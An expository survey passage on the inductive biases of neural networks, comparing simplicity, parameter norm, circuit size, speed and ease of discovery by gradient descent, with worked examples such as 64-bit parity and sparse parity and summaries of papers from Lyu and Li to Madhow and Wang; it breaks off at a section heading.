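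On image classification, the algorithm improved little on ReLU, and when it started from ReLU it ended with a very similar function. When the network had to output the class number as a quantity instead of choosing a category, the algorithm found irregular activation functions that made the network clearly more accurate. On 16 tabular data sets, where ordinary networks often do worse than decision trees, networks using the activation functions it found matched the trees. The improvements came with more complex learned functions, so the usual preference for simplicity had been limiting the networks' accuracy.

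Teney and colleagues measured complexity by how much a network's output rises and falls along straight lines between training examples. This measure is closer to smoothness than to description length. A rapidly oscillating sine wave scores as very complex, although its formula is short. Their results show that designers can change the bias by changing one component, but not that the component controls a preference for short programs.

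### Volume and the learning coefficient

P(f) can also be understood as a volume. Each weight is one dimension of a space, and P(f) is the share of that space, weighted by how likely each starting setting is, in which the network computes f. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, extends this idea to networks whose outputs vary continuously. It considers how much volume lies around a solution if the loss may rise by a small amount ε, and how quickly that volume shrinks as ε gets smaller:

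V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

The formula leaves out a slowly changing logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and a low value means the volume shrinks slowly. Suppose a network has two weights and the extra loss is w₁² + w₂². The settings within the tolerance form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the extra loss is only w₁², the second weight doesn't affect it and the settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2. Making the tolerance 100 times smaller shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100 but the strip's only by a factor of 10.

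The learning coefficient λ matters most for a Bayesian learner, which starts with some probability on every weight setting and updates it according to the data. If two solutions fit n examples equally well, their probabilities are roughly proportional to n^(−λ). With a million examples, a solution whose λ is lower by 1/2 gets about 1,000 times the probability. Gradient descent may not behave this way.

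In simple cases, λ is half the number of weights that matter, so a low λ resembles a short description. But the standard theory connecting λ to description length assumes that every weight setting computes something different and that the loss rises in every direction around its lowest point. Neural networks violate both assumptions. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) developed a version of the theory without these assumptions.

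Urdshals and colleagues start from minimum description length, the principle that a model is better the more briefly it lets someone transmit data. The sender first describes the model and then uses it to describe the data. In their scheme, a model that occupies a share 2^(−k) of the weight space, within the allowed tolerance, gets a description of k bits. They prove that the total message for n examples is longer than the shortest possible one by about λ log n. Solutions with low λ therefore have short descriptions in this code.

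The code depends on the network, though. The sender and the receiver must both know the architecture, and the functions with short descriptions are the ones that architecture computes over a large volume. Description length in this sense is defined by volume. Kolmogorov complexity uses a general programming language instead, and its connection to volume holds mostly in one direction. Dingle and colleagues' argument implies that a function with a large volume must have a fairly short program, provided the architecture also has a short program. But a function with a short program can still have a tiny volume, as the 1001 function shows.

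Volume may sometimes favor a slower program. One example is a computer that occasionally misreads bits of its program, where each bit's error rate is treated as a weight. If a single misreading changes the answer, the loss grows with the square of the error rate, and that bit can add 1/2 to λ. If the program repeats the calculation three times and takes a majority vote, one misreading no longer changes the answer. The square term in the loss then vanishes, so for small error rates the loss grows no faster than the cube of the error rate, and the bit adds at most 1/3. The program is now slightly longer and takes about three times as many steps, but it tolerates more errors. Nobody knows whether network training also favors such programs.

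Urdshals and colleagues also tested the link between volume and compression on the Pythia language models, which have up to 6.9 billion weights. They rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss rose by 0.5, and estimated λ separately. Models with a higher estimated λ needed more precision, and the relationship was nearly linear over a large part of training (R² about 0.98).

Each line connects versions of one model at different points in training, and the estimated λ rose as training went on. Any quantity that rose steadily would also fit well, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it appears. The estimates of λ also depend on settings the researchers choose, and nobody knows the true values for models this large.

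### Fast and slow versions of the same function

Functions with short descriptions often take few operations to compute, at least among functions of seven bits. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that P(f) falls as the Lempel–Ziv complexity of f increases, and also as the size of the smallest logical formula for f increases. Formula size counts operations, so it is close to circuit size. These experiments therefore can't distinguish a preference for functions with short descriptions from a preference for functions that need small circuits.

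They are even less informative about different ways of computing one function. For example, the chain and the tree for 64-bit parity compute the same function f, and P(f) includes every weight setting that computes f, whatever method it uses. Even if we knew P(f) exactly, we couldn't tell whether most of those settings use the fast method or the slow one.

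## Parameter norm and what it measures

Unlike P(f), parameter norm depends on the weights, not only on the function they compute. The chain and the tree for 64-bit parity use different weights and can have different norms, so a preference for small weights could in principle favor one over the other. Which one it would favor depends on how the network is built.

### How training keeps weights small

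Under plain gradient descent, weight decay has the same effect as adding a penalty to the loss:

training loss + (λ/2) × (sum of the squared weights)

λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the earlier two-weight example, where the input (1, 2) must give 5, gradient descent alone doesn't change weights of (5, 0). With a λ of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1, weight decay shrinks the weights by 0.1% per step, while gradient descent keeps correcting the fit. The part of the weights that doesn't affect the output on the training example halves about every 700 steps, and the weights move to within about 0.2% of (1, 2), the smallest-norm fit. Weight decay can also cause grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later begins to do well on new ones.

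Small weights can also arise without a penalty. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, lists other causes, including small starting weights, noise in the training steps and stopping training early.

The effect is less obvious in classification, because the usual losses keep falling as the network becomes more confident and never reach zero. Suppose the two-weight network only has to give the input (1, 2) a positive score. The weights (1, 0) do this, but (10, 0) give a lower loss. Without weight decay, the weights grow forever, so their norm never settles at a minimum.

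The direction of the weights can still settle. Every training step moves the weights along (1, 2), so their direction approaches (1, 2) from any starting point. This direction gives the largest margin for a given norm, where the margin is the score a network gives the correct class on its least confident training example. Weights of length 1 give a margin of about 2.24 along (1, 2), but only 1 along (1, 0). Reaching a margin of 1 therefore takes a length of about 0.45 along (1, 2) and 1 along (1, 0).

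*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extends part of this to deep networks. Its theorem covers networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. For ReLU networks without bias terms (constants added to each sum), that power is the number of layers, so doubling every weight in such a network with three layers makes its output eight times larger.

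To compare networks of different sizes, Lyu and Li divide the margin by the norm raised to the same power. They prove that once the network classifies every training example correctly and the loss is low enough, a smoothed version of this normalized margin never falls. The direction of the weights also approaches solutions that satisfy the first-order conditions for this problem:

minimize the sum of squared weights, subject to a margin of at least 1 on every training example

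First-order conditions mean roughly that no tiny change of direction would improve the solution at a steady rate. Meeting them guarantees the smallest norm overall for a linear classifier, but not for a deep network. Lyu and Li note that it is easy to construct cases where gradient descent misses the best margin. If the chain and the tree both satisfied the conditions, the theorem would allow training to end at either, even if one had a much larger norm. For ReLU networks, the proof also assumes infinitely small training steps.

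The effect can be slow. The norm of an L-layer network grows only as the L-th root of the logarithm of training time. Lyu and Li trained image classifiers on handwritten digits for about 10,000 passes through the data. The normalized margin reached about 0.00018 with a constant learning rate and about 0.0012 when they raised the learning rate as the loss fell. Networks trained for an ordinary length of time may therefore be far from the direction the theorem describes.

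### When gradient descent lets the norm grow

With squared error, a network can fit its data exactly with finite weights, so training has no need to increase them forever. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, describe a problem where it does so anyway. The network must fill in the missing entry x of a two-by-two matrix whose other entries are known:

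| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | x | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 |

Any value of x fits the data. The usual norms are smallest at x = 0, but a large x brings the matrix close to rank 1, so that each row is nearly a multiple of the other. At x = 100, changing the entries by about 0.01 in total would make the matrix exactly rank 1. Reducing the norm therefore moves the matrix further from low rank.

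Razin and Cohen train a network with two or more layers and no ReLUs, so the matrix it learns is the product of its layers' weight matrices. If the training steps are infinitely small and the starting weights are balanced between layers, the sign of the matrix's determinant (x times the bottom-right entry, minus the product of the other two) never changes during training. Under common methods of choosing random starting weights, the determinant is positive half the time. Every exact fit has a determinant of −1, so a network that starts with a positive determinant can approach an exact fit but never reach one.

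This forces x to grow. Once training has brought each known entry within 0.01 of its target, the two entries that should be 1 have a product of at least 0.98, and the bottom-right entry is at most 0.01. The determinant can then be positive only if x is at least 98. As the loss falls toward zero, x and every norm of the matrix grow without limit, while the matrix approaches rank 1.

Earlier researchers had conjectured that gradient descent from small weights finds the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. Razin and Cohen's result shows that this isn't true in general, for the nuclear norm or any other norm. Their theorem is about the learned matrix, but the network's weights must also grow without limit if their product does. A two-layer network could fit the data exactly at x = 0 with squared weights that sum to only 4. Gradient descent without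 weight decay therefore doesn't always minimize the parameter norm either.

The counterexample doesn't apply to training with weight decay, because growing the weights further would eventually add more to the penalty than it takes off the loss. It also depends on the corner entry being exactly zero. If that entry is a small number ε, the proof guarantees only that x reaches a size of roughly 1/ε. The result also depends on the sign of the determinant at initialization, so the outcome here comes from the path training takes, which fits the ease-of-discovery explanation.

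Razin and Cohen suggest that gradient descent minimizes rank instead. In their experiments, it also tended to find low-rank solutions for arrays with more than two dimensions, which correspond to a type of nonlinear network. But low-rank matrices are both simpler to describe and faster to multiply by, so finding them doesn't show whether gradient descent favors simplicity or speed. For a 100-by-100 matrix, reducing the rank to 1 cuts both the numbers needed to write it down and the multiplications needed to apply it to a vector from 10,000 to about 200.

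### Small weights and short formulas

Even when training keeps the norm small, the norm can measure different things in different networks. *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025) introduced a simplified two-layer network in which the relationship between the norm and what it measures is exact. *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025) analyzes this network in detail.

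The network's inputs are bits, and its first-layer weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden unit checks one condition, such as "x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0". It has a weight of 1 for each bit that must be 1, −1 for each bit that must be 0, and 0 for every other bit. A fixed bias makes the unit active only if the whole condition holds. The second layer outputs 1 if any hidden unit is active, and the network can also flip this output.

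Such a network is a logical formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), a list of "and" conditions joined by "or". The XOR of two bits is "x₁ and not x₂, or x₂ and not x₁", which mentions variables four times. The first layer has four nonzero weights, one for each mention, and their squares also add up to 4. The smallest possible first-layer norm, measured as the sum of squared weights, therefore equals the length of the function's shortest DNF formula.

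Parity needs a very long formula in this language. For k bits, the shortest has length k × 2^(k−1), which is 32 for four bits, 448 for seven, and about 6 × 10²⁰ for 64. The chain and the tree each need only 63 XORs for 64 bits, but neither fits into two layers of this kind. The restriction on the weights also matters, since the earlier one-hidden-layer network with unrestricted weights computes 64-bit parity with only 64 ReLU units.

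Mingard trained these networks on 16 to 96 of the 128 possible seven-bit strings. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't work on weights with only three values, so Mingard used a random search that is more likely to accept a change if it lowers the loss or, with weight decay, the norm. By Mingard's approximation, weight decay multiplies a function's probability by e^(−λK), where K is the length of its shortest formula. With λ at 0.01, weight decay makes a function 37% as likely as before, relative to one whose shortest formula has 100 fewer mentions of variables.

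When the target was the parity of four of the seven bits, the search with weight decay found the shortest formula, which has eight conditions of four variables each. For parities of up to four bits, it did almost as well on new strings as a procedure that always returned the shortest formula consistent with the data. Weight decay stopped helping on larger parities. On the parity of all seven bits, more training data made the results on new strings worse.

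These results show that a penalty on the norm can act as a penalty on formula length. They provide no evidence about a preference for fewer layers, because every network in the experiment has two layers. Like the earlier work on P(f), they also can't distinguish a preference for short descriptions from a preference for small circuits. A greedy search designed to resemble SGD gave similar learning curves, but neither method is gradient descent on an ordinary network.

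### Small weights and small circuits

Jacot (2026), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, connects weights to circuit size in deep networks with ordinary continuous weights. The theorem covers networks that keep a running total from layer to layer (residual networks) and have separate weights in every layer. Jacot doesn't use the sum of squares. In its simplest form, the measure is a weighted ℓ₁ norm, meaning a weighted sum of the weights' absolute values:

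R = Σ |θᵢ| × (typical size of ∂f/∂θᵢ)

Here θᵢ is a weight, and the second factor is how strongly the network's output responds to a small change in it. A weight contributes little if it is small or if the output hardly depends on it.

We can relate R to circuit size by pruning the network. Suppose we remove connections at random and enlarge the ones that remain, so that each weight keeps the same value on average. The errors from different connections then partly cancel. If we keep each connection with a probability proportional to its contribution to R, we need only about R²/ε² connections to keep the typical error near ε. For example, a network with a million weights that each contribute 0.00001 has R = 10, and keeping about 10,000 of its connections gives an error of about 0.1. Each remaining connection takes a modest number of gates, so a fairly small circuit can approximate a network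 with low R, however large the network is.

This argument ignores how changes to different weights interact, so the proof uses a more complicated measure that is at least half the simple one. Jacot then proves that a network with complexity R has an approximating circuit of roughly R²/ε² gates. He also proves that a circuit can be converted into a network whose complexity is roughly proportional to the number of gates and also increases with depth.

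The two bounds don't match. Converting a circuit into a network and back can square the number of gates. If the smallest circuit for a task has 1,000 gates, minimizing Jacot's measure guarantees only a circuit of about a million gates. Jacot suggests that this worst case may arise only for functions whose best circuits go through very irregular intermediate steps. The bounds also depend on how smooth the function is, so the measure reflects more than circuit size. For example, a sudden jump from 0 to 1 takes few gates to compute, but a network needs large weights to approximate it closely.

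The theorem applies to functions that are hard to approximate accurately. Suppose the smallest circuit that comes within ε of a function has about ε^(−γ) gates. Jacot calls the case where γ is above 2 "Harder than Monte Carlo", because averaging random samples reaches an error of ε with about 1/ε² samples. Halving the error then takes more than four times as many gates.

A sum of functions then takes relatively few gates to compute, because a circuit can sample many of the functions roughly and only a few precisely. Jacot defines a function's complexity from the number of gates needed at each level of accuracy, and the complexity of a sum is at most a constant times the total complexity of its parts. This property, a form of convexity, often makes optimization easier. Jacot infers a γ of about 18, far inside the regime, from the rate at which language models' errors fall with more data.

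The extra charge for depth could matter for speed. If a circuit has n₁ gates in its first layer, n₂ in its second and so on, the number that appears in Jacot's construction is:

(n₁^(2/3) + n₂^(2/3) + ...)^(3/2)

If each XOR counts as one gate, the upper bound on the complexity a network needs is about 500 for the chain and 129 for the tree, although both have 63 gates. Because these are only upper bounds, they don't prove that the chain requires more complexity than the tree. Jacot thinks the exponent is probably an artifact of the proof or of the way the measure is defined.

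Ordinary weight decay doesn't minimize Jacot's measure. It penalizes the square of every weight equally, regardless of how much the weight affects the output. Suppose a ReLU unit has one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1. Changing them to 10 and 0.1 leaves the function and the simple version of R unchanged but raises the sum of squares from 2 to about 100. Jacot moved away from the sum of squares because, in deep fully connected networks, it mainly tracks a kind of rank. The theorem therefore supports the idea that penalizing some measure of weight size favors small circuits, but not that weight decay does.

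The theorem also does not show what gradient descent does. No known algorithm for finding the smallest circuit for a task does much better than brute force. Jacot hopes to show that gradient descent finds approximate solutions by learning one part of a circuit at a time, and describes the current result as a first step.

### Small weights and short programs

A short program can take a very long time to run. Jacot points out that in such cases, looking for the smallest circuit works less well than looking for the shortest program, because a circuit needs separate gates each time it repeats an operation. Musat's theorem covers a type of network that can repeat operations without extra weights.

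Musat studies looped Transformers that have a halting unit and gain one extra position of working memory with each iteration. Every weight must be a multiple of a fixed precision δ, up to a fixed maximum. For a function f, the theorem says:

(smallest sum of squared weights that computes f) / δ² ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

K(f) is the length of the shortest program for f. The ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. Because no nonzero weight can be smaller than δ, the left side is at least the number of nonzero weights. Limited precision therefore makes the norm behave like a count of connections. The theorem also holds for other norms, such as the sum of absolute values.

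The proof converts networks into programs and vice versa. To turn a network into a program, Musat removes the units that have no nonzero incoming weights. The program then lists the remaining connections. Locating each of n connections takes about log₂ n bits, so the list is about n log₂ n bits long. The program also needs a simulator for looped Transformers, but the simulator's length doesn't depend on f. A network with few connections therefore has a short program.

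In the other direction, Musat stores a program in the pattern of zero and nonzero weights in a large matrix. Each nonzero weight could be in many places, so its location carries about log₂ K(f) bits, much more than its value does. A small circuit reads the matrix one entry at a time, using one counter for the row and another for the column. Another fixed set of weights acts as a universal computer and runs the program. A short program therefore needs only a small norm.

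The theorem describes very long programs, and the approximation can be poor for shorter ones. For a program of 2²⁰ bits (about a million), K/log₂ K is about 52,000. Musat's construction would use about 390,000 nonzero weights to store that program, not counting the circuits that read and run it. Other constructions might do better at this size, but the formula shouldn't be taken as an estimate for networks in use.

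The theorem also applies only to the smallest possible norm, not to the solutions gradient descent actually reaches. Musat shows that training with weight decay would compress the data almost as well as possible if it found the global optimum and the strength of the penalty suited the complexity of the task. But no algorithm can compute K(f) in general, or even approximate it reliably, so no training method can find the smallest-norm network in every case.

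Musat also asked whether random weights in these networks favor short programs, as the work on P(f) found for ordinary networks. In the limit of very large networks with independent random weights, almost none have a small norm if the expected number of nonzero weights grows without bound. If that number stays finite, almost none of them ever produce output. These partial results suggest that a connection between the smallest norm and the shortest program need not extend to the typical network.

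### Repeated steps with separate or shared weights

Jacot's and Musat's theorems have different consequences for speed. In an untied network, every repetition of a step needs its own weights and so adds to the norm, whereas a looped network reuses the same weights, so extra iterations don't increase the norm. A preference for small weights can therefore look like a preference for speed in an untied network, but not in a looped one.

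The chain and the tree for 64-bit parity make the difference concrete. Consider a network of blocks, where each block has one layer of ReLU units and passes on only what it computes. A block can compute the XOR of two bits as:

ReLU(a + b) − 2 × ReLU(a + b − 1)

The squared weights in this formula, including the constant, add up to 10. Copying a bit unchanged to the next block takes one unit, whose squared weights add up to 2.

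In an untied network with 63 blocks, the chain uses one XOR per block and copies the unused bits forward. This takes 62 copies in the first block, 61 in the second, and 1,953 in total. The tree uses all its bits in every round and finishes after six blocks, then copies only its answer through the other 57.

In a looped network, the chain can reuse a block that contains one XOR and 62 copies, which move the remaining bits one place closer to the XOR for the next iteration. The tree can reuse a block with 32 XORs, which combine all the bits in pairs and leave half of the places empty each time.

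| | Chain | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds needed | 63 | 6 |
| Sum of squared weights, 63 untied blocks | 4,536 | 744 |
| Sum of squared weights, one looped block | 134 | 320 |

Penalizing parameter norm favors the fast solution in the untied network and the slow one in the looped network. In the looped network, the chain needs only one XOR circuit, because each iteration reuses the same weights, whereas the tree needs 32 XOR circuits side by side. These totals are for circuits built by hand, and others have a smaller norm, such as the network that adds up the bits and folds the total. The totals still show that the same penalty can favor opposite solutions in different architectures.

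The comparison changes in residual networks because the running total can hold bits without any weights to copy them. The norm of an untied residual network therefore depends mainly on the number of XORs. The chain and the tree both have 63, so their norms are about the same. Small weights then favor fewer operations, not fewer steps in sequence. A penalty on the norm, like a preference for small circuits, would therefore encourage the shortcut described earlier, which skips the last 32 bits when they are always zero in training.

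Looped Transformers share weights across positions in the input as well as across iterations. One XOR circuit can therefore combine all 32 pairs in the tree's first round, so the chain loses most of the advantage it had in the table. The difference in norm depends mainly on the instructions for choosing which bits to combine, which are short for both methods. Skipping the last 32 bits barely reduces the norm, because the same circuit handles every bit.

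If an untied network learns a solution with few operations, small weights could therefore be the reason. They are a much weaker explanation if a looped Transformer trained without a ponder cost stops after fewer iterations than it could use. A later section covers what trained looped networks do on similar tasks.

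## Solutions that gradient descent finds easily

Description length, parameter norm and speed are properties of a finished network, whereas ease of discovery also depends on how training searches for it. If two rules fit the same data, the network may learn whichever one training reaches first. Once the loss is close to zero, the gradient is too, so it barely moves the network toward the other rule.

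### Fast to learn and fast to run

"Speed" can mean how soon training finds a solution or how little computation the solution takes to run. Suppose the inputs are strings of 50 random bits. Deciding whether at least half the bits are 1 takes 49 additions and a comparison. Each bit matches the right answer about 56% of the time, so gradient descent can improve every weight from the first step.

Computing the parity of three particular bits takes only two XORs. But no single bit or pair of bits gives any information about the answer, so using one of the right bits barely lowers the loss until the network also uses the other two. The parity rule therefore takes longer to learn, even though it runs faster. A speed prior depends only on how much computation a solution takes to run, so learning a solution early is not evidence of such a prior.

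Quick learning may instead be a sign of simplicity. Lyle, Schut and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection*, relate it to Bayesian evidence, which is the probability that a model assigns to the whole data set before seeing any of it. The logarithm of the evidence is a sum with one term for each example:

log P(D) = log P(D₁) + log P(D₂ | D₁) + ... + log P(Dₙ | D₁, ..., Dₙ₋₁)

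Each term is the negative of the model's loss on an example it has not yet learned from. Suppose two models predict ten yes-or-no labels. The first is at chance on the first two labels and then gives each correct label a probability close to 1, so it gives the data a probability of about 1/4. The second is at chance on the first six labels before it does the same, so it gives the data a probability of about 1/64. The model that learns faster therefore has 16 times the evidence.

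The same sum measures description length. Someone with the same model could reconstruct the labels from about 2 bits in the first case and 6 bits in the second. A model that learns from few examples therefore allows a short description of the labels.

For linear models and infinitely wide networks, Lyle and colleagues prove that losses recorded during a suitable form of gradient descent give a lower bound on the log evidence. Their results for ordinary deep networks are preliminary. Among small networks trained on pictures of clothing, those with a lower total training loss did better on new pictures. When SGD trained a weighted combination of networks, it gave more weight to those that did better on their own. Speed in this work means how few examples a model needs to learn, so a slow program would score as well as a fast one that needed the same number of examples.

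### Sparse parity

In a sparse parity task, the answer is the parity of a few of the input bits, and the learner isn't told which ones. With 50 inputs, there are 19,600 possible sets of three bits, so naming the right set takes about 14 bits of description. There are about 15.9 million sets of six, so naming one takes about 24 bits.

In principle, the six-bit task needs only slightly more data than the three-bit task. After 24 random examples, the expected number of wrong three-bit sets that still fit is about 0.001. Six-bit sets reach the same level after 34 examples. The solutions are also similar in size. Three bits take two XORs in two rounds, and six bits take five XORs in three rounds. With the hand-built XOR circuit from the previous section, the squared weights add up to 20 for three bits and 50 for six, not counting any copying.

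But the second task is far harder for gradient descent. A wrong set of bits gives 50% accuracy even if it contains all but one of the right ones, so accuracy doesn't improve as a guess gets closer to correct. According to *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022), a known lower bound implies that to find k relevant bits among n, gradient descent with a constant level of noise needs a number of computational steps that grows as n to a power proportional to k. This difficulty comes from the search method, since Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve simultaneous linear equations, finds the right bits quickly when the labels contain no errors.

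Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of small network on tasks with 10, 20 or 30 input bits, of which two, three or four were relevant, drawing fresh examples at every step. For every combination of network, batch size, initialization and loss, the network solved the task within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs, using at least one of four learning rates. The time needed grew roughly as a power of the number of input bits, and that power was larger when more bits were relevant. In longer tests with 50 input bits and three relevant ones, most networks stayed near chance for a long time and then improved suddenly.

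None of a million training runs succeeded early, which is evidence against reading such a curve as a sign that SGD searches at random until it happens to find a solution. A random search is more likely to succeed on its first try than on any later one. How long a run took depended mainly on its starting weights, not on which examples it was trained on.

The paper's theory explains what happens during the plateau. For a ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1, the gradient for a relevant bit depends on how well the unit's on-or-off state correlates with the parity of the other k − 1 relevant bits. The gradient for an irrelevant bit depends on how well that state correlates with a parity of k + 1 bits. For even k, the first correlation is larger by on the order of n^(−(k−1)/2), so gradient descent can strengthen the weights on the relevant bits while the loss hardly changes. Detecting this difference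 takes roughly n^(k−1) examples.

The experiments cover only small tasks, and the time needed grew faster than the initial power law as n increased. They still show that gradient descent can find functions that random guessing would almost never produce. Barak and colleagues state that a random network's chance of even noticeably correlating with a sparse parity falls exponentially with n, so P(f), the probability that random weights compute such a function, is tiny.

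When Barak and colleagues reused a limited set of examples and applied weight decay, some networks showed grokking. Gradient descent therefore does not always keep the first solution it finds, at least when a penalty continues to act on the weights.

### Staircases and leaps

Adding a term to the target function can make it much easier to learn. To see why, it helps to write each bit as +1 or −1, so that parity is just the product of the bits. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two functions of four relevant inputs:

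- the single product z₁z₂z₃z₄
- the "staircase" z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄

Gradient descent can learn z₁ almost immediately on the staircase, because z₁ alone predicts part of the answer. Learning z₁ makes z₂ easier to find, which in turn makes z₃ easier, and then z₄. On the single product, gradient descent has to find all four inputs together. With d inputs in total, the staircase takes about d steps and the single product about d³.

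Abbe and colleagues define a function's leap to capture this difference. The leap is the largest number of new inputs that any term adds to the earlier ones, when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. It is 1 for the staircase and 4 for the product. They conjecture that SGD with fresh examples needs about d^(leap − 1) steps, or about d steps if the leap is 1, for almost all choices of the terms' coefficients.

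The next table applies this to parities with 50 inputs. The last row ignores constants, which may differ between columns.

| | Parity of 3 bits | Parity of 6 bits | Parity of 6 bits plus parity of 3 of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits needed to name the inputs | 14 | 24 | 28 |
| Multiplications and additions | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Leap | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Approximate number of training steps | 2,500 | 310 million | 2,500 |

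The function in the last column has the longest description and takes the most operations to compute, but gradient descent should find it about as easily as the three-bit parity. Neither a preference for short descriptions nor a preference for fast computation predicts this.

Abbe and colleagues prove a version of the conjecture for two-layer networks trained one layer at a time on certain functions of Gaussian inputs. They also trained a network with 300 hidden units and 100 binary inputs on a sum of four products, which contained 1, 5, 9 and 14 of the inputs. The network learned the products one by one, with a plateau before each of the larger ones.

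These are separate tasks, each with its own right answer. They show that ease of discovery differs from simplicity and from the compute a solution needs to run, but they don't show which of the three matters most when several solutions fit the same data.

### Replacing gradient descent with random guessing

Replacing gradient descent with another search method can show how much it contributes to what a network learns. Guess-and-check draws random weights until a network fits the training data. Because it doesn't follow a gradient, it has no bias toward solutions that are easy to reach. It is most likely to find the solutions that take up the most volume among the weight settings that fit.

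In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) compared gradient descent with an estimate of what guess-and-check would find. In the main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units to tell even from odd handwritten digits. They did this a million times on the same 10,000 images, starting from new random weights each time and stopping each run once the network made no training errors. They then recorded how each trained network labeled 100 new images, which can be labeled in about 10³⁰ ways.

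Guessing weights that fit 10,000 images would take far too long, so Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian process instead. This statistical model matches random networks exactly only when their layers are infinitely wide. It mislabeled 1.61% of the new images on average, compared with 1.88% for SGD. The two methods shared 913 labelings, which accounted for 97.70% of SGD's results and 99.96% of the Gaussian process's. For the most common labelings, the two methods' probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The researchers found similar agreement with other optimizers, network types and data sets, including film reviews.

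This agreement is impressive, but it may partly reflect which images are hard. With an error rate under 2%, most labelings have only a few mistakes, and there are about 167,000 ways to make three or fewer mistakes on 100 images. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different images were nearly independent, so they could estimate the probability of a combination of errors by multiplying the probabilities for single images. Two methods that tend to misclassify the same images would therefore produce many of the same labelings, even if they worked quite differently.

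The match was also much weaker when the researchers randomized 20% of the training labels. The error rate was 5.80% for the Gaussian process and 13.4% for SGD, and only 24.3% of SGD's results were labelings that the Gaussian process also produced. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the search method matters little when some functions have vastly more volume than others, and more when the differences are smaller. With Adam and a different loss, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the error from 1.13% to 2.67%, and a higher learning rate undid part of the increase. A later section covers learning rates in looped and untied networks.

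In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) ran guess-and-check directly on very small training sets. They reported that guess-and-check and another search method that uses no gradients both reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's. They concluded that networks can do well on new data without a special bias from gradient descent.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, trace much of this result to the starting weights. They produced 2,000 small image classifiers with SGD and 2,000 with guess-and-check, all fitting the same 16 pictures of the digits 0 and 7. With Chiang and colleagues' starting weights, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, SGD reached 83.6% accuracy on new pictures and guess-and-check reached 82.8%. With standard starting weights, which are smaller in large layers, SGD reached 96.3%, while the accuracy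 of guess-and-check hardly changed.

Large starting weights produce large outputs, so the loss is tiny once a network labels the training pictures correctly. SGD then has almost no gradient and effectively stops. Large starting weights do not affect guess-and-check, because multiplying all the weights in one layer of these networks by the same positive number does not change any label.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found, which already fitted the data perfectly. Further training almost always improved their accuracy on new pictures. Good solutions must therefore have been a fairly small share of the ones that fit, and SGD moved toward them. The networks that SGD found also had larger margins, so it took larger changes to the input to change their answers. This resembles the preference for large margins described in the previous section, although Peleg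 and Hein measured margins relative to a network's sensitivity to its inputs rather than to its parameter norm.

All the guess-and-check comparisons used at most 32 training pictures from two classes. Labeling pictures by coin toss would get all 16 right about once in 65,000 tries and all 32 right about once in 4 billion, so guessing quickly becomes impractical as pictures are added. The results may not hold for networks trained on thousands or millions of examples.

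### How width and depth change the comparison

Peleg and Hein found that widening the layers made SGD more accurate but barely changed the accuracy of guess-and-check. Adding layers made guess-and-check less accurate, and SGD either got worse too or stayed about the same. They attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture, but note that depth often helps when there is more data.

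*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves related results for networks that multiply several matrices to recover an unknown low-rank matrix from a few measurements. As the layers get wider, the entries of a random product behave increasingly like independent random numbers, so matching the measurements gives no information about the rest of the matrix. With linear or tanh units, guess-and-check then does no better than ignoring the data. An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent from small weights succeeds on a linear two-layer version of this problem.

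Depth has the opposite effect here. A product of many random matrices is usually close to rank 1, which is what the proof assumes about the unknown matrix, so the probability that guess-and-check fails falls roughly in proportion to 1/depth. But in Peleg and Hein's image experiments, depth made guess-and-check worse, probably because depth changes which functions random weights tend to produce, and this helps only if those functions suit the task.

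*Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that Chiang and colleagues' result still holds with a different loss, but not with an architecture designed to have no preference for simple functions. The original networks also have bad solutions with a low loss, but random sampling rarely finds them.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a more general guarantee for guess-and-check. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d can compute the right answers, and a larger network of width W and depth D fits n examples. If the larger network's weights are a random choice among all those that fit, its error rate on new inputs is, with high probability, at most about:

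w × d × W × D / n

This leaves out constants and logarithms. The guarantee holds because the large network can contain the small one in an enormous number of ways, with the leftover weights free to vary within limits. Functions that a small network can compute therefore take up a lot of volume.

Width and depth affect the formula equally, so a small network of width 10 and depth 3 gets the same guarantee as one of width 3 and depth 10. The factor d is there because small changes to the weights can build up from layer to layer. A deep computation might therefore need more precise weights and have less volume, in which case random sampling would favor shallow ones. But the formula is only an upper bound on the error, and Madhow and Wang show that some deep networks are stable enough to avoid most of this effect. With a large network of width 100 and depth 20, the bound is also uninformative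 for both small networks until there are well over 60,000 examples.

### What agreement with random sampling shows

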